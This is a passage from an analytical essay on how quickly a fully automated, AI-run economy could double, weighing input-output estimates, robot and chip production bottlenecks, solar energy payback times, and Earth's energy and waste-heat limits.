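The alternative is to run everything on electricity. The emergency rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. But the emergency rate requires factories to run all night, and four hours of storage is too little for that. Binder accepts that a solar grid would need more. The economy would have to buy more batteries, keep other power stations or let some factories stop after dark, so 0.45 is probably too high if it runs on sunlight alone.

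Binder's combined corrections give an emergency rate of 0.59, or a doubling every 1.2 years. This assumes that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital, and that delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The rate is too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, because switching to solar power with batteries lowers growth more than doubling the capital needed for mining does. With the same delays, the solar figure would be perhaps 0.4, or a doubling about every 1.75 years.

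People would also want some of the output. Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months, and that the goods going to people would double just as often.

### Two rougher estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure with a much simpler calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They started with US manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The research note prints both figures in billions, but it must mean trillions.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce new factories of equal value.

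Several things would change this. New factories take time to build and robots would cost money, but automated plants could run at night. Davidson and Hadshar think these effects roughly cancel out. They also expect AI to run factories two to four times as productively, which brings their estimate down to about a year or less. Binder's figures include longer operating hours but no such productivity gain.

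Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and perhaps twice as productively, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, and today's robot prices are based on factories recovering their costs over many years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would make designing and managing robots cheaper.

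They put less weight on the robot calculation and call the whole note rough. They conclude in one place that robots would at first double in about a year, and in another that doubling would take a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years, so the slower figure has precedents, at least for single products.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting the manufacturing comparison, so the two are partly versions of the same idea. Binder's version is much better because it includes the mines and power stations that supply the factories. A power station needs far more capital per dollar of output than a typical factory, so leaving out power stations makes growth look easier than it is.

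### Getting there from today's economy

All of these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's has too many shops and offices and too few foundries, and almost no capable robots. Binder has a simple way to estimate the first doubling. Suppose investors start a fully automated sector from nothing and keep feeding it with money from the existing economy. Its capital *K* then grows according to

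d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *fY*

where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *Y* is the existing economy's yearly output and *f* is the share of that output that investors divert. If *K* starts at zero and *Y* stays constant, the solution is

*K* = (*fY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If each unit of yearly output takes *k* units of capital, that happens when *K* = *kY*, so the time to the first doubling is

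*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

About 13% of US output goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit for *f*. With *g* at 0.56 and capital worth three times yearly output, the first doubling takes 4.7 years. In practice the old economy would need some of that investment for repairs. If investors divert 5% of output instead, the first doubling takes 6.3 years, and at 0.1% it takes about 13. Halving *g* delays the doubling more than halving *f* does, by two and a half years compared with just over one when *f* starts at 13%.

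For a more realistic answer, Binder built a 71-sector model of the transition, described in AI Frontiers. A planner decides how much each industry produces and where new capital goes, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals can double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, Binder uses electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

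With equipment running at emergency levels, the time until utilities reach two and four times their present output depends on saving and delays as follows:

| Maximum share of output invested | Delay for new capital | Time to double | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
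| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

The central estimate is that the economy doubles in four to five years and doubles again in about two more, or about three more if people invest only 30%. The second doubling is faster because the economy has by then built the industries it was missing. Tearing down old buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and houses contain little that is useful for building a steelworks.

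These times assume that existing plants start running day and night immediately. If they keep their present hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no delays and every spare resource invested, compared with 2.4 years at emergency levels. So the shift to round-the-clock work saves about two years, but it would have to happen while robots were still scarce.

People could fill some of the gap. In AI Frontiers, Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. Davidson and Hadshar go much further in Forethought, suggesting that people working under AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, through better workers, better-run firms and a large move into manual jobs. That figure is hard to reconcile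 with Binder's data. Better instructions might help a bricklayer work faster, but a power station that already runs most of the week can't produce ten times as much. A tenfold increase would need a great deal of new equipment, which takes time to build.

### Could factories build the robots fast enough?

Binder's model has about 20 million robots at work around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. Epoch AI instead studied robot production by counting factories and parts. It asked how fast output could rise from the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots made worldwide in 2025 if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, with ordinary human managers and workers running the expansion.

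Wartime production gives some idea of how fast output can grow. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing to a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. Across the closest comparisons, a surge in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

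Building new factories delays everything at the start. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although an existing car plant can switch to a new product in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and the car industry is already larger than that.

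The part that most limits humanoid robot production is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI thinks suppliers could increase production 10- to 30-fold within a few years, because reducers need far less precision than computer chips.

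If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Epoch AI considers 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million plausible, but thinks anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. If production started at 200,000 a year, climbed steadily to 10 million a year after three years and then doubled once more, the total would pass 20 million near the end of the fourth year. Binder's path therefore fits the plausible range but not the clearly achievable one, which would give only about 3 million robots after three years.

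Dexterous hands could make this worse. Tesla's Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Epoch AI estimates that hands of that complexity could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. But the study leaves out robots that help build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves. The study supports Binder's assumption that robots would not be the main constraint in the first years, but it doesn't test the power supply, which is the slowest part of the model.

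### Chip factories

Chips could be a bottleneck that is not visible in the tables. An engineer at one of Samsung's US chip factories argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that even AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, with humanoid robots to help, would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to only about 17 or 18% over two to three years.

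The engineer's case is that some steps in production would stay slow even if all labour were automated. A leading chip factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost about $300 million each and take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Once the factory opens, a single batch can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have historically needed one to two years of running batches to find out why some chips fail. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but each batch would still take months. Robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except repairs.

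The engineer has worked on exactly this problem but calls the 20–30% improvement a guess. The estimate also covers only two to three years, and many factories started on the first day would still be under construction by then. Growth can still be fast when factories take years to build, because companies can start many at once. For chip output to grow at 0.6 a year when each factory takes three years, companies have to start about six factories for every one they finish. This is expensive, but Binder thinks the economy could afford it because chips are a small part of total capital.

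It is less clear that money could buy the equipment. At the same growth rate, and with 12 to 18 months between order and delivery, ASML and its suppliers would have to start roughly two machines for every one they finish, and some of those suppliers have no competitors. The tables can't show this because they group all semiconductors together, and in 2017 no company was yet using extreme-ultraviolet machines for mass production. The 71-sector model is even coarser, and Binder accepts that it could miss a bottleneck within one of its larger sectors, although he doubts it.

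How much this matters depends on how many chips an automated worker needs. On Binder's central figures, replacing all 160 million or so American workers would take about 1.2 million servers, or 10 million AI chips, and Nvidia already sells millions of comparable chips a year. If AI needs 100 times as much computing, which is within the plausible range, it would take a billion chips. Binder agrees that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly. Factories could also use older chips for some of the work, since making these doesn't require ASML's most advanced machines. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the first few doublings than to rule them out, but the length of the delay is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

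### A planner's best path and frozen technology

The 71-sector model finds the fastest path a planner could choose, but real economies have no such planner. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

This objection seems right about the planner. Investors would not know in advance which industries would run short, and many would wait to see whether the first automated factories made money. The equation for a separate automated sector is less vulnerable to the objection because it requires only a small group of determined investors. Even with 0.1% of output, they would double the economy in about 13 years if they reinvested almost everything throughout. If they took out enough to halve the sector's growth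 rate, the first doubling would take 24 years.

Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. Two countries might start at the same size, both able to grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. This gives governments a strong reason to invest, especially since factories can make weapons. But the calculation isn't a forecast, because people might want fewer goods than the machines could make, or governments might restrict the machines.

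Binder goes too far in claiming that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. The calculation makes it hard to blame slow growth on ore or building times alone, but it doesn't rule out an economy that could double every year or two and still grows more slowly.

The other large assumption is that technology stands still, which mostly makes the estimate too low. It implies that factories would keep using methods suited to human workers and human wages, and that no manufacturer would ever switch to a cheaper material. Methods designed for machines would probably raise the growth rate considerably.

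The robots are the exception, because the calculation assumes that they already exist, are affordable and last. Lee's worry about elbow motors bears on the last of these assumptions. A $30,000 robot that lasts a year costs about a ninth as much as the labour it replaces. If it lasts only six weeks, replacing it costs as much as paying the people, and the economy loses most of the advantage of automation. Repairs would cost less than new robots, but would still have to be cheap and quick for Binder's rates to hold.

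If the robots are good enough, the assumption that technology stays fixed could not hold for long. Binder points out in AI Frontiers that AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and that the technology they invented would change how factories work.

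## How much faster could better technology make it, and where does Earth set a limit?

Binder's estimate of yearly doubling assumes that a robot economy would keep today's methods, and even its office blocks. Later parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drop this assumption. Binder estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if factories could choose among current and past methods. New technology might allow energy production to double in weeks, but at that pace, energy production would run out of room on Earth within a year.

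### Faster growth with existing methods

Robots don't need offices, payroll departments, locker rooms or driver's cabs. Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, which assumes that builders match the fastest construction times on record. Leaving out everything that exists only for human workers raises the rate to 0.88, or a doubling every nine and a half months. Most of this gain comes from not building offices and shops. Binder is more confident in it than in the other gains.

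Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when interest rates are 5% a year. But an economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold in 30 years, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. It would be better to build a flimsier machine and use the steel saved to build another one.

Labour would be so cheap that factories could use more of it and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. AI could also bring average factories closer to the best ones. A plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close a third of that gap. All four changes together give a rate of about 1.28, or a doubling every six and a half months.

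It is hard to know how far labour could replace machinery, because economists have measured this only for small changes in wages. Binder therefore looked at what factories did when they employed more people. The maximum growth rate implied by US input-output tables has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, companies replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per tonne of steel. If labour were almost free, a mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

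Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades, and let each use the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Adding better management, cheaper equipment and no offices gives a rate of 1.69–1.84 a year, or a doubling in under five months. A more cautious version compares only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, and removes only what people need. It gives 1.12, or a doubling every seven and a half months.

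I find the cautious version more convincing. The fastest figure depends on how much cheaper each type of equipment could be made, which the AI model Claude estimated without any measurements. Old-fashioned methods would also need more robots per tonne of output, so Lee's worry about repairs would matter more.

### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to build. The machines that start work today were started by the smaller economy of *L* years ago, so the growth rate *g* satisfies

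*g* = *a*e^(−*gL*)

With a delay of half a year, the results are:

| Growth rate with no delay (*a*) | Growth rate with a half-year delay | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 0.70 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.13 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 2.65 | 25 days | 3 months |

The delay reduces the slowest economy's growth rate by less than a fifth and the fastest's by almost three-quarters. From the top row to the bottom, machines become 20 times as productive, but growth becomes only about 6.5 times as fast. A very fast economy would therefore gain more from quicker building than from better machines. AI could shorten some delays, such as waiting for permits, but concrete still has to harden, and engineers have to heat a new furnace lining slowly so it doesn't crack.

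### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, a fleet of these panels could grow by at most a tenth of its size each day, doubling about once a week. In general, the growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time.

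With today's technology, energy has the tightest limit of this kind of any industry. In Binder's all-electric economy, powered by ordinary solar farms, electricity generation takes 1.6 years to replace the output it uses itself, directly and through its suppliers. Machine-tool factories take about a month. Electricity's replacement time alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year, and the other industries lower the maximum to 0.48.

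Ordinary solar panels need heavy materials because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a solar grid that would last only one year. The panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over fields, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Machines would unroll it and staple it to the ground. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Aluminium lines carry the power. Iron-air batteries store it by turning iron ore into iron, then release it by letting the iron rust.

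For each watt of average output sent 1,000 km, the panels take 0.15 MJ to make, the cables and converters 0.57 MJ and the batteries 0.17 MJ, or about 0.9 MJ in total. A watt is one joule per second, so the system takes roughly 900,000 seconds, or ten days, to generate the energy used to make it. Transmission accounts for most of this energy, so the time falls to four days if factories use the power on the spot and rises to 28 days if the power is sent 3,000 km.

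Someone also has to build the smelters and factories that make the grid. In a slow economy, a smelter spreads the energy used to build it over decades of production. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only weeks old, so each tonne of aluminium carries a much larger share. Binder's estimates for 36 processes imply that the payback time in days is about 10.4 + 154*g*, where *g* is now the growth rate per day. At the maximum rate, *g* times the payback time equals 1:

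*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tried four designs, with and without batteries and long power lines, and added up to twelve days of delay at every link in the supply chain. The shortest possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

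The design relies on some unproven parts. Nobody yet makes the double-layer perovskite cells on a large scale, and the battery catalyst would have to last a year, but laboratories have run it for only hundreds of hours. The factory sizes are also a weakness because they are Claude's estimates, but with factories as expensive as today's, the 13-day figure rises only to 32 days.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation covers only energy. In Binder's model of the present, mostly fossil-fuelled economy, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up with a fast solar grid, but doesn't test whether vehicles, robots and computer chips could. A batch of advanced chips now takes about 90 days to pass through a factory, long enough for the grid to double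 five times. So energy alone wouldn't prevent the economy from doubling in weeks, but the evidence that the whole economy could double in months is much stronger.

### Would building robots make robots cheaper?

Growth might also speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar point out in Forethought that if robots and other machines become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. To estimate how soon this might happen, they use experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more.

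Across the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times to halve costs. Energy industries need two to ten doublings, and chemicals need one to ten. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but they are an exception. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

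This difference has a large effect on an economy that starts by doubling once a year:

| Doublings of output before the growth rate doubles | Time for 12 doublings (about 4,000-fold growth) | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 hours |
| 3 | 5.6 years | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 8 years | 3 months |
| 10 | 11 years | 6 months |
| Never speeds up | 12 years | 1 year |

The top row is impossible for anything like an industrial economy, because the last doubling would take less time than it takes to deliver goods. The middle rows are more reasonable, but they still assume that past cost savings would lead to faster growth.

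Binder's historical tables give a reason to doubt this. American manufacturers gained seventy years of experience after 1947, but the maximum growth rate fell because much of what they learned was how to save labour. Experience would raise the growth rate only if it taught them to use less capital. Engineers would have a strong incentive to learn how to do that once labour was cheap, but the old curves don't measure how quickly they would learn.

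Davidson and Hadshar also consider whether Earth might fill up with robots before doubling times became very short. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, which is more than 12,000 for every person. Since manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 so far, production could grow a billionfold. On a typical experience curve, that growth would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours.

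But robots have this much room to grow only because there are so few of them now. Mines, steelworks and power stations already exist in huge numbers, and their energy use could double only about 12 times before sunlight on Earth ran short. If their growth rate doubled after every three doublings in energy use, the twelfth doubling would take six weeks, as in the table. Davidson and Hadshar accept that another kind of equipment with a slower experience curve could limit the growth in robots.

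### Flies, rats and nanotechnology

Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, according to Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar choose these animals over bacteria, which double in hours, because the animals have brains and can respond to their surroundings. They imagine machines that multiply like animals and then, on instruction, stop and build something more useful.

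The comparison shows that no law of physics prevents a machine with a brain from copying itself in days, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast an economy could grow. Rats in a barn eat grain that took months to grow, so the rats and their food supply couldn't keep doubling together every six weeks. Rats also make only more rats, while an industrial economy has to reproduce its smelters, power lines and chip factories. Binder makes a similar point about the fastest algae, which double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

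Living things copy themselves so fast partly because they are small. A small object has more surface for its weight, so it can take in materials faster. An engineer replying to Binder estimated that a self-copying machine shop built at one-fifth of normal size could double every five weeks. Most of its processes would run five times as fast, although ovens and electric motors wouldn't benefit in the same way. The small shops could later build full-sized ones.

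The most extreme version of this idea is nanotechnology, in which machines assemble products at the scale of atoms. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that it could make whatever an engineer wanted. Binder argues that even nanotechnology would be limited by the need to store and move energy. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a battery can hold, and power lines still need metal, so a nanotechnological economy spread across a continent would also take weeks to double. If it did all its work where the sunlight fell, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

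It is also unclear how soon anyone could invent such machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* questions the assumption that radical technology is held back mainly by a shortage of brilliant workers, and so would arrive within a couple of years of very capable AI. Because of nanotechnology, weeks may not be the fastest possible doubling time, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

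### How many doublings fit on Earth

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. That is less than 12 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit in under 12 years. At 3% annual growth, it would take about 270 years.

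The figure of 3,000 is probably too high. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight striking the planet at about 8,600 times current energy use. Clouds, the atmosphere and the angle of the ground reduce what people could use by a factor of about four, according to Reflective Disequilibrium (2020). That leaves about 2,150 times today's energy use, or 11 doublings, even if people captured and used all the light that reaches the land and oceans.

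Binder's plastic film would turn about a fifth of the light into usable power. Covering all the world's land with it would produce about 6,000 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts), 300 times the roughly 20 TW that people use now. Covering only deserts, about a third of the land, would produce around 100 times current use. These figures slightly understate the gain, since a unit of electricity is more useful than a unit of fuel. The desert ceiling is still almost seven doublings above current use, only five fewer than Forethought's ceiling.

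Land would become scarce long before sunlight. All the plants, plankton and solar panels on Earth use only about 0.5% of the sunlight absorbed at the surface, according to Clamons's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*. But farms already occupy an estimated 45% of the world's arable land, and large solar farms compete with wildlife for space, so people might reasonably stop building well before they had covered the Earth's surface.

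Some minerals would run short even sooner. Binder's design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium before it reached 100 TW, only five times today's energy use. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other designs could probably avoid caesium. A copper shortage would be harder to avoid. Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, but by the same essay's figures, the estimated 1,500 million tonnes of resources would be enough for only about 1,700 TW, with panels covering less than a third of the land. Manufacturers would have to use more aluminium instead. They would also have to recycle nearly all the metal every year, because the panels last only a year.

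### Waste heat

Nuclear power would avoid the need for so much land, but almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added. Earth gets rid of extra heat by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. In their model, the warming Δ*T* is given by

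Δ*T*/*T* = (1 + 4*Q*/((1 − *A*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1

Here *T* is the normal surface temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C), *Q* is the waste heat, *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Ten times today's waste heat would warm the planet by 0.1°C, 100 times by 1.2°C, and 1,000 times by 11°C. The model leaves out changes in the atmosphere that could follow, so the real warming would probably be greater.

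A rise of 12°C could make large parts of the world too hot for people to survive. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) calculates that this rise corresponds to energy use of about 22,000 TW, or 1,100 times the current level. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that a rapid rise of 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide.

Nachtrieb and Smith use a much higher threshold, which they call the Kelvin Limit, at which waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that reaching it would take 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. Their calculation applies that rate to all the world's energy use, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable well before water boiled.

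| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings | Time if energy doubles yearly | Time if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's panels on all deserts | 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 2.2 years |
| Binder's panels on all land | 300 | 8.2 | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| 12°C of warming from nuclear or fossil energy | 1,100 | 10.1 | 10 years | 3.4 years |
| Forethought's estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 11.6 | 12 years | 3.9 years |
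| All sunlight striking Earth | 8,600 | 13.1 | 13 years | 4.4 years |
| Kelvin Limit | 22,000 | 14.4 | 14 years | 4.8 years |

The highest estimate of the ceiling is 220 times the lowest, but an economy that doubled every year would grow from the lowest to the highest in less than eight years. Large errors in these estimates would therefore change the date it reaches the ceiling by only a few years.

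Solar power causes less warming than nuclear power because most of the sunlight would have heated the planet anyway. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar power thermodynamically safe in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. That is too strong, because dark panels also absorb light that bright ground would have reflected.

Black solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity, placed on ground that would otherwise reflect 30% of it, add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three from a nuclear plant. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, covering the deserts with these panels would warm the planet by a little under 2°C. Reflecting about 2% more of the incoming sunlight elsewhere would cancel this warming.

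### The thermodynamic case against explosive growth

Some critics think that limits on heat and energy would stop an AI boom much earlier. In Technosphere's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues that AI can't cause explosive economic growth because thermodynamic constraints tighten too quickly. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must use to erase each bit of information. Herrmann-Pillath adds that real computers can't reach this minimum, that more efficient computers encourage people to use more computing, and that faster product cycles would consume more materials.

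These points are mostly right, but he doesn't estimate where the limit lies. Forethought's figures suggest that chips could become about three million times as efficient before reaching Landauer's minimum. If real chips got only within a factor of 1,000 of that minimum, they could still do 3,000 times as much computing with the same energy. Extra demand for efficient computers would bring the economy to Earth's ceiling sooner, but wouldn't keep growth slow on the way there.

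Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. They sketch a curve in which runaway growth exceeds Earth's heat limit when AI-managed production reaches about ten times current human production, though that number is only illustrative. They worry that ecosystems could fail suddenly instead of warming gradually. That is possible, but ten times today's waste heat would still add far less warming than greenhouse gases already do.

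Physical limits wouldn't stop explosive growth from starting. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that such limits would block it this century, because the economy is so far from them. But if energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach 3,000 times today's level in about 30 years, so explosive growth in energy use on Earth would also have to end this century.

Output could continue to grow after that if energy were used more efficiently. Computing has plenty of room to improve, but heavy industry has very little. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so greater efficiency could at most double the metal they make from the same energy. Any further growth in heavy industry would need energy from beyond Earth.

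## What could keep growth slow even after full automation?

Since physical limits wouldn't stop explosive growth from starting, the reasons for slow growth after full automation would probably be economic or political.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra explained that both sides of this argument appeal to history. People who expect slow growth point to the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew by about 2% a year. Electricity, washing machines, radio, television and computers all arrived in that time without visibly raising the growth rate. Many economists conclude that new technologies sustain 2% growth, and they expect AI to do the same. People who expect fast growth point to the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC.

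Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, said that some informed people think AI will add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others think the economy will grow by 1,000% a year or more at its peak. An economy doubles about every 30 years at 2.3% growth and every three and a half months at 1,000%.

One theory fits both records. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop broke around 1900 because people in richer countries had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is why AI differs from electricity or computers. Labour is the only major input that an economy can't get more of by investing, and full automation would change that.

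People who expect slow growth reply that the data on ancient economies are too poor to rely on. Even if the data are right, a new bottleneck could appear. Growth has become roughly 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. Erdil and Besiroglu use this to calculate a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth becomes a further ten times faster. They lower the figure after looking at specific bottlenecks, and an estimate based on a single event is very weak.

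### What growth models predict

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025, consider what happens if machines take over production, research or both. If machines can replace workers everywhere in production, yearly output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are how much each of them produces. Since machines can make machines, *A* is also the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year. If *A* is 0.6 and people reinvest half of what the economy makes, the stock of machines grows by about 30% a year, ignoring wear, even if nobody invents anything. Better technology then raises the growth rate itself. If *A* improved by 2% a year, growth would reach 60% after 35 years and keep rising.

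Land and minerals would hold this back somewhat. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If they kept a 5% share and machines earned the rest, doubling the machines would multiply output by 1.93 instead of 2, and growth would settle at

*g* = *g*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − *α*)

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of technology and *α* is the share of income earned by things the economy can make more of. That share is about a third now, so growth is 1.5 times *g*<sub>A</sub>. After full automation it would be 20 times *g*<sub>A</sub>. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put technological progress in American business at 1.2% a year since 1950. At that rate, the formula gives growth of 1.8% today, which is about right, and 24% after full automation. Growth would then be just short of explosive, even with technology improving no faster than it has since 1950.

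Automating research alone has a much less certain effect. Suppose machines do all the research while production still needs people. Technology then improves at a rate

*g*<sub>A</sub> ∝ *K*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

where *A* is now the level of technology. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed things up, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Since production still depends on people, the number of machines can grow only as fast as technology and the population. With a constant population, progress therefore speeds up without limit only if *λ* is greater than *β*. A common estimate for the whole economy, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is that *λ* is only about a third of *β*. Automated research would then produce a burst of progress that fades.

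The burst could still be large. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers, roughly as many as the world has now, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months. *λ*/*β* is also much higher in some industries than in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek put it at about 5 for computer chips and above 1 for software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates research fields in which progress in one speeds up research in others. When AI fully automates software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years.

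Such results depend on millions of researchers being able to work usefully at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel work have mattered little so far because researchers were scarce, but could matter much more once they aren't. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds some evidence of a similar problem inside AI companies, using data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of its model, where progress requires experiments at the largest scale, extra researchers are of almost no use without extra computing power.

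If machines do both production and research, higher output pays for more machines, which do more research, which raises output again. Growth then speeds up without limit if

*λ* / (1 − *α*) > *β*

With *λ* at a third of *β*, growth accelerates only if *α* is above two-thirds. Today's economy is below that threshold, but one where 95% of income goes to machines would be well above it. Up to a third of income could go to land, minerals and irreplaceable people without preventing acceleration. In the equations, accelerating output becomes infinite on a particular date, so in reality something they leave out would stop the acceleration before then.

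Not all economists accept this account of research. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the account implies that rich countries are already growing about as fast as they can, because they are short of workers and researchers. In some rival theories, profit limits growth instead. An inventor makes money only until someone invents something better, so if progress were too fast, nobody would have time to recover the cost of research. Automating research might then do little for growth. But this wouldn't stop machines from building more machines, so the case for fast growth is stronger for automated production than for automated research.

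### Weak links and cost disease

The condition for runaway growth assumes that land and people keep a constant share of income. If they became the scarce part of the economy, their share could rise until they limited the growth of everything else.

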